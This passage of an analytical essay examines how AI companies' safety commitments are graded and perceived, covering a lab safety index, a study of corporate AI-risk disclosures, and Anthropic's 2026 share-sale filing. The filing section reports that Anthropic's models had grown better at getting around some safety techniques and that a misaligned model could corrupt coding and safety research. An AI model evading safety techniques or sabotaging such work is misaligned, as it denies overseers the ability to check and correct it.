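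That credit does not explain the ranking, because the five companies stay in the same order, with similar scores, when the two areas are left out. Existential safety is also where the leading labs do worst, so including it lowers Anthropic's average. Anthropic leads OpenAI on current harms, which include privacy and the handling of incidents, but the two have the same grade on existential safety.

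Warning about AI doesn't guarantee a good grade either. Elon Musk has done so for longer than most executives, yet his company xAI received an F because the reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team. The Musk Foundation's donations to the institute make that grade more credible. Mistral, a French company whose leaders play down extreme risk, came last. It objected, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies that release open models and let customers add their own safeguards.

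Wang and colleagues' method favours labs that publish a lot, whatever the subject. They argued that this was fair because companies control their own scores by deciding what to disclose. The method also favours large labs with staff to write the documents. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for makers of advanced models, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Labs that publish on extreme risk tend to score well, but they are also among the richest, and no audit shows how much of their score is due to their research and how much to their wealth.

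In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the labs, collecting 539 documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model searched the documents for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk.

Of the sampled companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Critics would expect the opposite if the whole industry were using distant dangers to hide present ones. But the sample included only publicly traded companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs critics mostly have in mind. Mentioning discrimination in an annual report also does not show that a company does anything about it.

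Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power or the pressure to race at the expense of safety, though a panel of 272 experts had ranked both among the most severe risks. Public pressure may not be enough to change this. Saeri and colleagues point to a precedent in Britain, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the government required them to report those emissions.

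### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must tell buyers about the risks and can be sued if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, is therefore a rare document in which a lab describes its safety commitments under legal liability.

Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Anthropic also said that its models were doing more of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt that work. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it might become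 less able to measure how well aligned they are.

Warnings in a prospectus are poor evidence of sincerity, because even a cynical company would include them to protect itself from investors who later lose money. Their tone is more informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice ("concerns have been raised"). If warnings of catastrophe were mainly a way to attract investors, Anthropic had little reason to be so reticent in a document written for them.

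Mowshowitz's other conclusions support Anthropic's critics. He found that the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to competitors if it fails at this, and that it won't slow down alone. Anthropic does have unusual safeguards. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. But the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

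Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing said little about the risks to everybody else. That is mostly a criticism of securities law, which requires companies to inform investors but not the public.

Anthropic's account of regulators is the part of the filing most relevant to its standing with governments. It said that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. The word "have" presents this as something that has already happened, not only as a future risk. That fits the events of June 2026, when officials whom Anthropic had warned about Mythos took a related model offline. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also fears investigations,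 selective enforcement, and worse treatment in contracts and staff visas. Anthropic nevertheless told investors that it expected to keep campaigning for regulation that could slow its own growth.

### Credit or a higher standard?

Anthropic told investors that any safety controversy could be "significantly damaging", regardless of fault. Some of the criticism it has received suggests that people judge it by a stricter standard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called Coxon's departure all the more striking because Anthropic had made responsible development part of its identity. The organisers of the November statement acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were racing too, but singled it out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Four labs had weakened their promises to pause, but only Anthropic became the subject of a statement with more than 1,000 signatures.

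Psychologists have found something similar in how people judge individuals. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and colleagues reported that people judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who lied about behaving well, because condemning others sends a false signal of virtue. Participants did not think badly of people who condemned an act while admitting that they sometimes did it themselves. Anthropic has long admitted that it builds technology it considers dangerous, which may have protected it from similar judgment. This would fit its critics' use of "quietly" and "branding", since both words imply that it hid something.

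Anthropic might have been the target for other reasons. It was about to make the largest share sale in history, and an attack the day before was sure to get attention. Critics may also have chosen it because it was among the leaders in the technology they feared. OpenAI had no share sale that week, so nobody can tell whether it would have drawn a similar statement.

Anthropic's reputation also suffered less from its broken promise than the higher-standard theory would predict. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the February change and told the company to reverse it, but they still gave Anthropic the best grade. It kept its C+ from the previous winter, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Anthropic's grade may partly reflect good work in other areas rather than leniency.

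One of those reviewers, David Krueger, signed the November statement, as did the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre. Signing it doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds. The grades compare Anthropic with xAI and Mistral, while the statement compares it with its own warnings, and a company can get the best grade and still fall short of its warnings. Krueger's grades are confidential and may have been harsher than the average.

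If breaking a promise hurts a lab more than never making one, labs have a reason to promise less. The pledges that replaced the old ones are safer for the companies because a lab that promises to pause only if its competitors do can keep its word without ever pausing.
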